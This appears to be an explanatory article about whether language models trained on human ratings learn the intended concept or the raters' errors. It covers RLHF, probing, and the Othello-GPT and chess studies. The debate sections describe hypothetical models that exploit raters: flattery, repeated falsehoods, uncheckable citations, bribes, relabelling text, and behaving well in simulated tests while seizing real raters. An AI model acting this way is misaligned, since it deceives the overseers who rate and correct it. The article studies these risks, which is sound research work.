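# Do language models trained on human ratings learn the intended concept or the rating proxy? The evidence from chess, Othello and reward models

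## What is the difference between learning a concept and learning how people rate it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Companies turn these models into chat assistants partly by training them on human ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The ratings are a proxy for something else, such as whether an answer is true or whether advice would work. But raters make mistakes, and a model that fits their ratings closely may learn those mistakes too.

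A model trained this way could learn the intended concept or the rating proxy. The intended concept is what the people who set up the training want the model to learn, such as "true answer" or "winning move". The rating proxy is what the labels record, which is what a given rater, player or scoring program would approve or choose, including any errors.

### From next-token prediction to human ratings

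Training begins with next-token prediction. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. Training on a large part of the web this way produces a model that continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large base model from Meta responding to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with digressions about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and calendar trivia.

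Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For an assistant, the examples are questions with good answers, and the model still learns to predict the next token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, the first stage of turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

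Writing example answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so the next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such work, but agreement doesn't show that they were right, because raters can share the same mistake.

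The contractors' rankings then serve to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number, r, meant to predict which answer people will prefer. The standard formula is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss has no term for truth, so if true answers get higher scores, it is because raters chose them.

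The harm done by raters' mistakes depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic, meaning that raters share them and they can be predicted from the case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method into modern deep learning, assumes a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, a sensible model of accidental slips. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 95% of the time and slip on the other 5%. The best-fitting scores then put the better answer ahead by about 2.9 points, and more slips would only narrow the lead. Now suppose the worse answer has a feature that fools raters nine times in ten. The best-fitting scores then put the worse answer ahead by about 2.2 points, so the reward model learns something other than the intended concept, and collecting more ratings of the same kind only reinforces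 the error.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and the algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates the answers at this stage. The score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output drifts from where it started. The algorithm maximises the average of the score r minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution is from the starting model's. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to get a higher score.

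Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a gap between the ratings they collected and what they wanted the ratings to measure. Their labelers had not written the prompts and could only guess what the user meant. The team also told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

Besides RLHF, developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result in place of a reward model. They still use human preferences for tasks that no program can check. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", and gives the example of choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish. With poems, the rater's taste may be most of what there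 is to learn, so the concept and the proxy are nearly the same. They can differ more when a question has a right answer that the rater cannot easily check, such as whether a long legal argument holds or a medical claim is sound.

### A worked example: 1,000 chess positions

Suppose raters mark the best move in 1,000 chess positions. They are right in 900. In the other 100, they choose a showy sacrifice (a move that gives up a piece on purpose) that loses the game. These mistakes follow a pattern, so anyone who has noticed it can predict which positions the raters will get wrong.

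A model that has learned the intended concept, "the winning move", matches 900 of the 1,000 labels, while one that has learned the rating proxy, "the move these raters would mark", matches them all. In the other 100 positions, the raters marked a sacrifice instead of the winning move, so the proxy has a much lower loss. For each of these positions, a model that gives the winning move 99% probability and the sacrifice 1% has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a model with those probabilities reversed. The totals over all 100 are about 460 and 1. The model that has learned the concept could reduce its loss by moving some probability to the sacrifice, but only by starting to predict which move the raters would mark instead of which move wins.

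Training therefore favours the proxy, if the proxy can be learned. If the raters' 100 mistakes had been random, a network could match them only by memorising the individual positions, and on new positions its best guess at the label would still be the winning move. Even a systematic mistake may be easy or hard for a network to learn, and people who have thought about this expect different outcomes. A real model may also learn something between the concept and the proxy, judging most positions correctly but partly sharing the raters' bias towards sacrifices.

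The model that learned the concept and the model that learned the ratings choose the same moves in quiet positions, where no tempting sacrifice is available, so no number of tests on such positions can distinguish them. A tester needs positions that the raters would misjudge, and someone who knows the right move without asking the raters. The second requirement is difficult to meet for chat assistants. If the only people available to judge a legal argument would fall for the same bad arguments as the raters, the model that learned the ratings passes every test, and the model that learned the concept appears to fail some.

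The proxy also depends on who does the rating. A grandmaster falls for fewer losing sacrifices than a beginner, so "what the grandmaster would mark" is closer to "the winning move". With better raters, the two models differ on fewer positions, but the problem is the same on the positions that remain.

### Present, used, aimed at

Saying that a model "knows" that a chess sacrifice loses can mean at least three things. The first is that something in the network's internal activity distinguishes losing sacrifices from sound ones. The second is that the model uses this information, so that its output would change if the information did. The third and most demanding is that the model's behaviour aims at the concept, meaning that it chooses the winning move across many kinds of position, including those where raters would prefer a different move.

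A network can learn a concept and still give the answer that mistaken raters would give. For example, chess raters might recognize a bad sacrifice when the opponent's refutation is short, but rate it as good when the refutation takes more than three moves. A network that predicts these ratings well may have to work out whether a refutation exists and how long it is. It would then represent the fact that the sacrifice loses and use that fact to predict the rating. When the refutation is long, it would still recommend the losing move, because the raters would rate that move as good.

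The usual evidence that a concept is present in a network comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers run the network on many positions, record the activations, and train the probe to predict, say, whether a given square holds a white piece. They then test it on new positions. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through a small network of its own. This makes it more powerful, but its success is harder to interpret because the probe may have computed the property itself from simpler features.

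Researchers commonly guard against this in two ways. One is to train the same probe on an untrained network, to see how much it can extract from random weights. The other is to train it on a control task with random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is called the probe's selectivity. High accuracy with high selectivity is good evidence that the network contains the information, but low accuracy is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that this probe cannot extract.

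*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a probe may pick up a different feature that happened to coincide with the intended one in its training data. "Winning move" and "move the raters would mark" coincide in 900 of the 1,000 positions. A probe trained on quiet positions could score perfectly, and we still wouldn't know which of the two it had found.

Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it, because later layers may ignore what the probe can read. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks internally. They recommend using probes as a source of hypotheses and consider it a misuse to judge a model's safety from probes alone.

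To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. One such intervention erases the information about the property. If a probe reads the property along a direction w, the researcher replaces the activations h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which removes the component of h along w, and checks whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the network relied on the information, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. The network may still use the information even if performance does not drop, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

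Another version of the test changes information in the network instead of erasing it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) adjusted a network's activations until their probe's output matched a board that differed in one square, then compared the network's next moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This test is harder to pass by accident than erasure, because the network's output has to change in one particular way.

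Interventions can support the claim that a network uses a concept, but not the claim that the concept is its aim. The network that predicts gullible raters would also respond strongly to them. Evidence of aim has to come from behaviour in cases where the concept and the proxy recommend different things, preferably cases unlike those in training.

### Why board games, and what the reader needs of their rules

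In a board game, answers can be checked without relying on raters. The rules determine the state of the board after any list of moves, so a short program can compute it exactly. In chess, the value of a position, meaning the expected result of the game from there, is nearly as easy to find. Engines such as Stockfish play far better than any person, and for positions with seven pieces or fewer, complete tables give the exact result under perfect play. Legal arguments have no comparable check. Even in chess, though, a position's value depends on who is playing. A sacrifice that loses against perfect defence may win most games between beginners, so "good move" can mean more than one thing.

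Othello is simpler than chess. Two players, black and white, place discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins. Each square has a name made of a letter and a number, such as F4. Because the four central squares are already filled, 60 names are enough to record any game, and Li and colleagues used these 60 as their model's whole vocabulary. A list of moves shows where players put discs but not each disc's current colour, because later moves may have flipped it several times.

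Chess is also played on an 8-by-8 board, with columns a to h and rows 1 to 8. Each side starts with 16 pieces of six types, which move in different ways, and a piece captures by moving onto an enemy piece's square. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot escape, but many games end in a draw. In the usual notation, "e4" means that a pawn moves to e4, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, and "x" marks a capture. "Nf3" leaves out the knight's starting square, so a reader has to know where the pieces are to follow the move. Chess programs often use a notation that includes both squares, such as "g1f3".

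An Elo rating measures a chess player's strength from results against other rated players. A player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Reward models use the same formula on a different scale, as Christiano and colleagues note, with answers in place of players and a rater's choice in place of a game. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Ratings are comparable only within a pool of players who play each other, so 1500 on a chess website and 1500 on the international federation's list do not mean the same strength.

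## Why do some expect the rating proxy to win, and others the intended concept?

A model that predicts the raters' mistakes fits their labels better than one that always finds the winning move, so training pushes towards the rating proxy whenever a network can learn it. People disagree about how often a network will learn it. The disagreement is partly about whether the proxy or the intended concept is simpler to learn, and partly about which one a model optimizes for once it can represent both.

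### Predicting the label or sorting the case

Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, described the choice in a 2015 essay called "Two Kinds of Generalization". He imagined training a system to label videos from examples that people had labelled. The system might learn to predict the label a person would give, or it might connect descriptions to videos roughly as a human brain does and label each video itself. Both systems would call a video of an apple "apple", but they could disagree about a video that shows only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A good predictor of human labels might answer "apple" because some people would take the money, whereas a system that labels videos by what they show would not give that answer.

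Ordinary videos rarely contain bribes, so the two systems would agree on almost any ordinary test. But a strong enough search for the inputs that the predictor of labels scores highest as apples would find bribes, threats and other ways to influence the labeller, and the two systems would disagree about those. Training a language model against a reward model is a similar but much weaker search.

Christiano connected the outcome to the kind of simplicity that the learning method favours. A search for short programs would tend to find a predictor of human labels, because program length doesn't include running time. A short program could in principle simulate a person in great detail and output the label that person would give, however long the simulation took. A search for small circuits would tend to find a system that classifies cases itself, because every operation adds to a circuit's size,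 and simulating a person who recognises apples takes at least as many operations as recognising apples. Neural networks are closer to circuits in this respect, since a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before each output. This favours the intended concept, though less strongly for current models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

But a network can predict labels without simulating anyone. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this reply in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Zack Davis's 2024 fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Wentworth wrote in Doomimir's voice and warned that he would not necessarily say all of it himself. He argued that people easily recognise the $100 message as a bribe aimed at the labeller, so a learner with roughly human ideas of simplicity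 could too. A rule such as "people say yes to money" takes little computation. So the circuit argument may count against an elaborate model of the rater, but a crude model can be enough to predict a systematic error.

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the two outcomes new names in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to output information it already represents. In their example, one network, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on questions whose answers they think they know. The reporter might become a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching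 the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

The two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give the same answers when the people labelling the training cases are right, but the human simulator has the lower loss when those people are fooled. Simplicity doesn't reliably favour the translator either. The predictor may represent the world very differently from people, which could make the translation long and intricate, while a model of a person would stay about the same size regardless. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways of favouring the direct translator, including penalties on the reporter's complexity and computation, and described a case that might defeat each one. They wanted a method that would work even in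 the worst case, so these cases are not a prediction that ordinary training produces human simulators.

### Errors that follow a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In item 20 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns their feedback faithfully learns an inaccurate description of what people want. He writes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them. He places the problem in the data rather than the learning algorithm, because the best predictor of human answers also predicts the errors, whatever algorithm is used.

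A network can carry a mistake over to new positions only if the mistake is "compactly describable", meaning that it follows a rule, such as the chess raters' tendency to overrate showy sacrifices. Human opinions contain similar regularities. A commenter on item 20 gave the example of asking people how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia. The commenter thought most would say there is no limit, because any other answer sounds heartless, though no society could spend without limit.

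Almost by definition, the best predictor of human answers also predicts humans' predictable errors. People dispute whether real training gets anywhere near the best predictor, and why a slightly wrong reward model should be a disaster. Eli Tyre, who also writes about AI risk, asked Wentworth the second question in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023).

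### Holding the concept, aiming at the rating

Wentworth separates what a model can represent from what its planning aims at. Suppose people train a model on ratings of how happy various situations are. He expects a capable model to have a concept of happiness much like the human one, because the concept helps to predict the world. He thinks ordinary pretraining would be enough to learn it, without labelled examples. But he doesn't expect the model's planning to take that concept as its target, though the model might use it for many other things.

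Wentworth expects the model to learn to pursue its own concept of the rating process. A capable model can represent both what makes people happy and what raters will score highly. Where these differ in training, a model that pursues high ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness. Wentworth thinks such cases are common, because people are poor judges even of their own happiness. He gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues took up 95% of his time but perhaps 30% of his memory. Anyone who rates the day that evening is rating something closer to the memory than to the experience.

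As Wentworth points out, Yudkowsky's item 20 describes what happens if a system optimises hard for the rewards people assign, but doesn't address whether training on human labels produces such a system. Wentworth thinks it probably does. He interprets Yudkowsky as expecting the system to learn an alien concept that is neither happiness nor the rating.

The consequences would depend on what the model takes "the rating process" to be. If it were the judgement of a hypothetical person looking at a few snapshots of the world, the model would arrange what the snapshots show and neglect everything else. If it were the actual raters, the model might lock them into suits that force their thumbs up. Tyre objected that raters would severely punish any such plan in training, including in simulated tests. Wentworth replied that a model with an accurate picture of its own training would distinguish the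 simulated people from the real raters, who assign the score. Seizing the real raters would raise the score, whereas they would give a low score if they saw the model seize simulated people. The model would therefore behave well in the simulation and badly outside it while pursuing the same aim, without any long-term plan to deceive. The argument requires a model that represents its own training in great detail, which Wentworth assumes.

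Tyre then asked whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth said it roughly would, because a model that aimed at ratings would no longer score higher than one that aimed at happy people. But the labels wouldn't determine which aim the model acquired, and the two aims could still lead to different behaviour after training. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described a small case of this in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Every picture of a smiling person has "happy" written on it and every picture of an unsmiling person has "sad", so a reward for happy pictures could be tracking either the face or the word. Once the AI can change the text, it produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Every label in Armstrong's example was correct, so removing raters' mistakes wouldn't have prevented this.

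### Wrong by a little, or very wrong somewhere

Tyre asked why a reward model must be exact to be safe, and Wentworth answered that it needn't be. He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. He sees this as a problem of generalisation rather than approximation. In his view, a rating that is slightly wrong everywhere does little damage, however hard a system optimises it, and the danger comes from a rating that is accurate on familiar cases but wildly wrong on others.

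A short derivation shows why a small error everywhere is tolerable. Let V(x) be the true value of an option x and R(x) its rating, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. An optimiser chooses the option a with the highest rating, while the option with the highest true value is b. Then

V(a) ≥ R(a) − ε ≥ R(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

If ratings on a 100-point scale are never off by more than 2 points, the highest-rated option is at most 4 points worse than the best one. Suppose instead that the ratings are exact for 999,999 options out of a million, all of which score below 100, and the remaining option is worthless but is rated 100. The average error is only 0.0001 points, but an optimiser that can reach every option will choose the worthless one. A reward model with a very low average error can therefore still be a bad thing to maximise.

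Tyre wasn't fully persuaded that approximation is harmless. At 20 he had tried to read as many pages per day as possible, and he drifted towards light, quick books. To him this looked like an imperfect measure rather than a failure to generalise. Wentworth didn't respond to the example, but his view could explain it, since pages per day may have tracked learning fairly well among the books Tyre was already reading and badly among those he turned to. Tyre still accepted the central claim that an approximation becomes dangerous where it diverges widely from the truth.

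Maximising a rating can still increase the true value even when the rating has large errors. One commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems on the subject with Drake Thomas, wrote the rating as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If the two are independent and extreme values are more common for V than for X, then choosing options with ever higher U also yields ever higher V. Another commenter objected that on unfamiliar cases a rating could lose nearly all connection with the true value, so treating it as the true value plus noise would be misleading. The first commenter agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption. It looks especially strong for raters' mistakes, since an answer that is good at fooling people may be bad for that reason.

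### How many examples would be enough?

Tyre's main hope is that enough examples will leave no region where the learned concept can go badly wrong. He imagines giving an AI a trillion situations he would call happy, such as picnics and films with friends, along with a thousand edge cases and some near misses, like a camping trip that somebody hated. His own idea of happiness is vague, but he thinks the examples could bound it along every dimension he cares about. He wouldn't mind if the AI decided that people running as computer emulations can be happy, but he would be horrified if it filled the world with beings that acted out having fun but had no experience of it. So the data would have to settle the question of consciousness, but could leave open what people are made of.

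Even a trillion examples can only teach a network how to treat the features that vary among them. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with forks. If an object resembles the training examples in most ways but has an unfamiliar number of tines, such as two or six, networks are likely to get it wrong. The proposed remedy is to include more edge cases, but somebody has to think of them. A passage from the website Arbital, quoted by Christiano (2016), discusses this problem for an AI that has to make a safe burrito. Its trainers could include a burrito with botulinum toxin, labelled as a bad example. The hope expressed in the passage is instead that the AI will stay close to the good burritos it has seen, so that nobody has to list every poison.

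Tyre's examples also have correct labels. If the people labelling happy situations share a mistaken view about money or commuting, a trillion labels will record that mistake precisely. Wentworth instead doubted that training on ratings would connect the AI's planning to its concept of happiness. He agreed that the AI would learn a usable concept, and even thought that things might turn out all right if its planning aimed at that concept.

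Tyre also questioned whether a model would learn the rating proxy first. A network early in training has no detailed model of its raters. It gets low scores for stabbing people and for shooting them, and "don't hurt people" is an easier generalisation from such cases than "do whatever this rating process would approve". If the model learns the simple rule first, some of it may survive when the model later becomes able to predict its raters. Tyre noticed that his hope depends on how far the model generalises. It has to generalise from stabbing and shooting to harm in general, or it will treat a new kind of weapon as allowed. But if it generalises all the way to the process that produced the ratings, the simple rule loses its influence.

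Wentworth replied that early habits of this kind resemble instincts. He suggested, as a rough claim with many caveats, that a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it plans using a model of the world and internal concepts, so instincts would matter less in more general systems. Tyre answered that GPT-4, the most capable public model at the time, seemed quite general but was probably closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. He also found an encouraging example in evolution. Natural selection made people seek status, though not as many descendants as possible, and they succeed at it in careers that no ancestor could have imagined. He admitted that he might be calling status the target only because evolution happened to make people seek it. By the end, Tyre thought Wentworth's argument gave a good guess about very capable systems, but he expected such systems to be strange in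 ways that neither of them had predicted.

### Reasoning with people's concepts

Pretraining is central to the case that Simplicia, the optimist in Davis's dialogue, makes about language models. In the comments on the dialogue, she argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and that human feedback then adjusts it a little. Text written by people is full of human concepts, so a pretrained model already has "helpful" and "honest" available before any rater scores it. Simplicia says such models are "reasoning with" human concepts, whereas Christiano's predictor of labels would be "reasoning about" humans. When Davis asked GPT-4 how a system might get good ratings, the seventh of its eight suggestions was to offer raters incentives to mislabel. GPT-4 did not bribe its own raters, and Simplicia concludes that being able to describe a way of exploiting raters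 is different from trying to exploit them.

Wentworth, again writing as Doomimir, had another explanation for the missing bribes. Raters know that a chatbot can't pay them, so tricking them would be a better way to earn a high rating than offering them money. He listed failures that raters would be unlikely to notice, such as repeating a falsehood they believe or supplying detailed citations that nobody has time to check. Pretraining would make raters easier to exploit in these ways, because the same text that teaches a model about honesty also teaches it what people tend to believe. Simplicia expected some flattery from models trained on ratings, but doubted that it would lead to threats and bribes. Another commenter complained that neither side had given numbers. Pretraining could make raters somewhat easier to exploit without making exploitation the usual result.

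Simplicia also distinguishes an ideal search from actual training. She agrees that searching all possible programs for the one that earns the most reward would find a program whose only goal is to seize the reward button. Real training starts from a pretrained network, changes it in small steps and stops early, and she thinks these details make a big difference. In a later dialogue, *The Standard Analogy* (Davis, 2024), she asks why gradual progress at making machines behave like humans shouldn't count as progress on alignment. One reader replied that she didn't seem to understand why Doomimir was pessimistic. The objection has some merit, because a pessimist who expects the trouble to begin when models can predict their raters well has no reason to be reassured by the good behaviour of weaker models.

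Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's item 20 relies too heavily on describing training by its supposed purpose, as in the phrase "faithfully learning a function". He added in the comments on Davis's dialogue that a network's outputs have no meaning of their own. If people label most handwritten 1s as "7", the network learns to put 1s in the slot that people call "7". It may still recognise 1s perfectly well, with only the slot's name wrong. This reply works well when labellers have in effect swapped two names, but less well when chess raters judge quiet positions correctly and fall for losing sacrifices, because no renaming of the moves would make their labels right.

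Turner also cited experiments with mislabelled images and weak teachers as evidence that networks can do better than their labels, but Wentworth drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. Turner does expect labelling mistakes to make some things go "meaningfully wrong", but denies that they are an obvious route to extinction. They may disagree partly because they are picturing different systems. A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue found Turner's arguments sensible for a model like ChatGPT, which learns by imitation and then from ratings of single actions, but not for a system that optimises much harder.

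In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that a model with strange internal drives might behave well enough in new situations, even if it never learns the human concept. He compares it to image classifiers, which seem to sort pictures in somewhat non-human ways and can be fooled by small changes that wouldn't fool a person. He argues that this doesn't show they are too unreliable to use. If the comparison holds, Yudkowsky could be right that training produces alien concepts but wrong about how badly they generalise. Much would depend on how hard the system searches for cases where its concept and the human one differ.

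### What an experiment could check

No experiment on a chess network will show whether maximising human ratings would kill anyone. But the two sides also disagree about smaller matters, which researchers can test if they have labels with known mistakes and a source of truth better than the labellers. Flattery in chatbots is weak evidence either way, since Simplicia expects some of it too. These predictions separate the views better:

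- On new cases where raters would predictably be wrong, Yudkowsky and Wentworth expect a sufficiently capable model to give the raters' answer. Tyre and Simplicia have more hope of the true answer, at least if the training examples were varied and mostly correct. In chess, the test is a new position with a tempting sacrifice that loses.
- If item 20 is right, a network should copy mistakes that follow a short rule and largely ignore equally frequent mistakes that follow none. If it recovers the truth about equally well in both conditions, the argument loses much of its force.
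- Wentworth, as Doomimir, reported hearing from people who train models that larger ones exploit raters' mistakes more. Turner expects larger models not to copy a weak teacher's predictable errors more and more. Researchers can keep the labels fixed, vary the size of the model and count the errors that it copies.
- Tyre's account of early training implies that a network learns the simple, mostly correct reading first and the raters' mistakes later. Its accuracy against the truth would then rise and later fall, while its agreement with the labels kept rising. Stopping early would help, though how much depends on how quickly the network learns the task compared with the mistakes.
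- If Tyre is right about variety, adding correctly labelled edge cases should improve a model's answers on stranger cases that it has never seen, including some that the raters would misjudge. Wentworth would expect the improvement to stop roughly where the ratings stop being right.
- A model that predicts its raters should change its answer when the rater changes and the case doesn't. It might recommend the losing sacrifice if the context indicates that a beginner will judge the move, and the sound move if a grandmaster will. A model that sorts cases itself should recommend the same move to both.
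- Wentworth and Simplicia both expect a capable pretrained model to contain the human concept, so finding it with a probe would not decide between them. A researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the truth while leaving its representation of the rater's opinion alone, then do the reverse, and see which change alters the answer.

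## Do models trained only on lists of moves keep track of the board?

Researchers have trained networks only on lists of Othello or chess moves, searched their activations for a representation of the board, and then altered it. It is harder to alter a language model's representation of truth and check the effect on its answers, because nobody can fully describe what that representation should contain, whereas a board is easy to describe completely. The board experiments test whether a network that learns only to predict the next item in a list comes to represent the hidden state behind the list, and whether it uses that state. This is a more basic question than whether a network would learn a concept or a rating, which these experiments can't answer because the lists contain no raters' mistakes to copy.

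Researchers often call such a representation a world model. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on several versions of Othello's rules, researchers have recently settled on a working definition: an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generates the data. For Othello, the hidden state is the position on the board. In reinforcement learning, the term usually means a model that predicts what will happen after each possible action.

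### Learning legal moves from random games

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. A program generated the games by picking legal moves at random, so they contain no strategy for the network to learn. The network started from random weights and received only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the rules, a picture of the board, or even the information that C4 is next to B4.

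With random games, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. If a position has ten legal moves, each should get 10%, and the average loss there can't fall below ln 10, or about 2.3. A network gets close to this limit only by identifying the legal moves, which takes some computation because the list of moves doesn't show the discs' current colours.

Li and colleagues checked the network's most probable move at each step of games it had not seen in training. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

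They trained the network again on a different set of 20 million games to test whether it had simply memorised games. Black has four possible opening moves in Othello, and none of the new games began with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games from training. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. The missing games weren't completely unfamiliar, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a game that opens with C5 is a mirror image of one that opens another way. But the network's input doesn't include boards, and mirroring a game changes the names of most of its squares. *Representation in large language models* uses this result to argue against the view that language models are only look-up tables, which store inputs with their outputs and have no output for an input they haven't stored.

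The network could still have learned many rules of thumb about which squares tend to be playable after which others. Li and colleagues used probes to test whether it had learned anything like a board.

### The first probes

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether the square was empty or held a black or white disc. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying 20.4% of squares even in the best layer. Probes on an untrained network misclassified 26.7%, so training the network seemed to have helped little. The untrained network is a fairly demanding comparison because random weights preserve some information about which moves players have made.

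Nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network, compared with at least 25.4% in the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the usual objection to nonlinear probes, that the probe itself might have computed the board. The result from the untrained network partly answers this, because the same kind of probe could not compute the board from that network's activations. But training seems to have produced features that nearly represented the board, leaving the probe to do the last step.

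### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the network that Li and colleagues had released and trained a linear probe on it to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. A square is "mine" if its disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the new labels, the probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

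The first two turns of a game show why the labels made such a difference. In Li and colleagues' coordinates, black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with F4, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White can then reply with F5, which leaves E4 black, or with F3, which turns it white again.

| Position | Colour of the disc on E4 | Player to move | Label for E4 |
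|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays F4 | Black | White | Yours |
| If white then plays F5 | Black | Black | Mine |
| If white plays F3 instead | White | Black | Yours |

Suppose the network represents the disc on E4 with a positive number for "mine" (the player about to move) and a negative number for "yours". If the disc is black and it is white's turn, the number is negative. If white plays F5, the disc stays black but the number becomes positive, because it is now black's turn. If white plays F3 instead, the disc turns white and the number stays negative. So a negative number means black on white's turns and white on black's turns. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't recover the disc's colour from this number correctly on both players' turns.

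The probe would still fail if it could also read whose turn it was. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The disc is black when t and m are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe needs weights a, b and c for which at + bm + c is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways to be black require

a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

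and adding these shows that c must be positive. The two ways to be white require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

and adding these shows that c must be negative. No choice of weights does both. A small nonlinear network can combine t and m without difficulty. Adam Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, reports Nanda's guess that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do exactly this.

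To judge the 99.6% score, we need to know what a probe could score without a real board to read. Nanda and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network doesn't help much, because their probe read at most 37% of squares correctly there, below the 61.8% they got by ignoring the network and guessing the most common state of each square at each turn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a more recent test on the same released network, uses a stricter baseline, which is how much of the board can be predicted from where players put their discs, without working out any flips. The linear probe for black and white scored below this baseline, so it gives no sign that the network had computed the flips. With the relative labels, a linear probe read 98.6% of squares correctly, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe did no better, as one would expect if the information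 were already in linear form.

In hindsight, labelling discs as "mine" and "yours" suits Othello because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, so the network can use one method on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also studied the attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier in the list, and found that some attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

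Nanda and colleagues also worked out part of how the network builds its board. Empty squares are easy to track, because a square stays filled once someone has played on it. The attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have appeared in the list of moves, and a probe that reads the activations just after them can tell empty squares from filled ones 98.9% of the time. Colours are harder, because a network with eight layers can't make up to 60 updates one after another, as a person would by updating the board after each move. They found that the network also represents which discs the latest move has flipped, but they did not explain how it computes the colours without going through the game in order.

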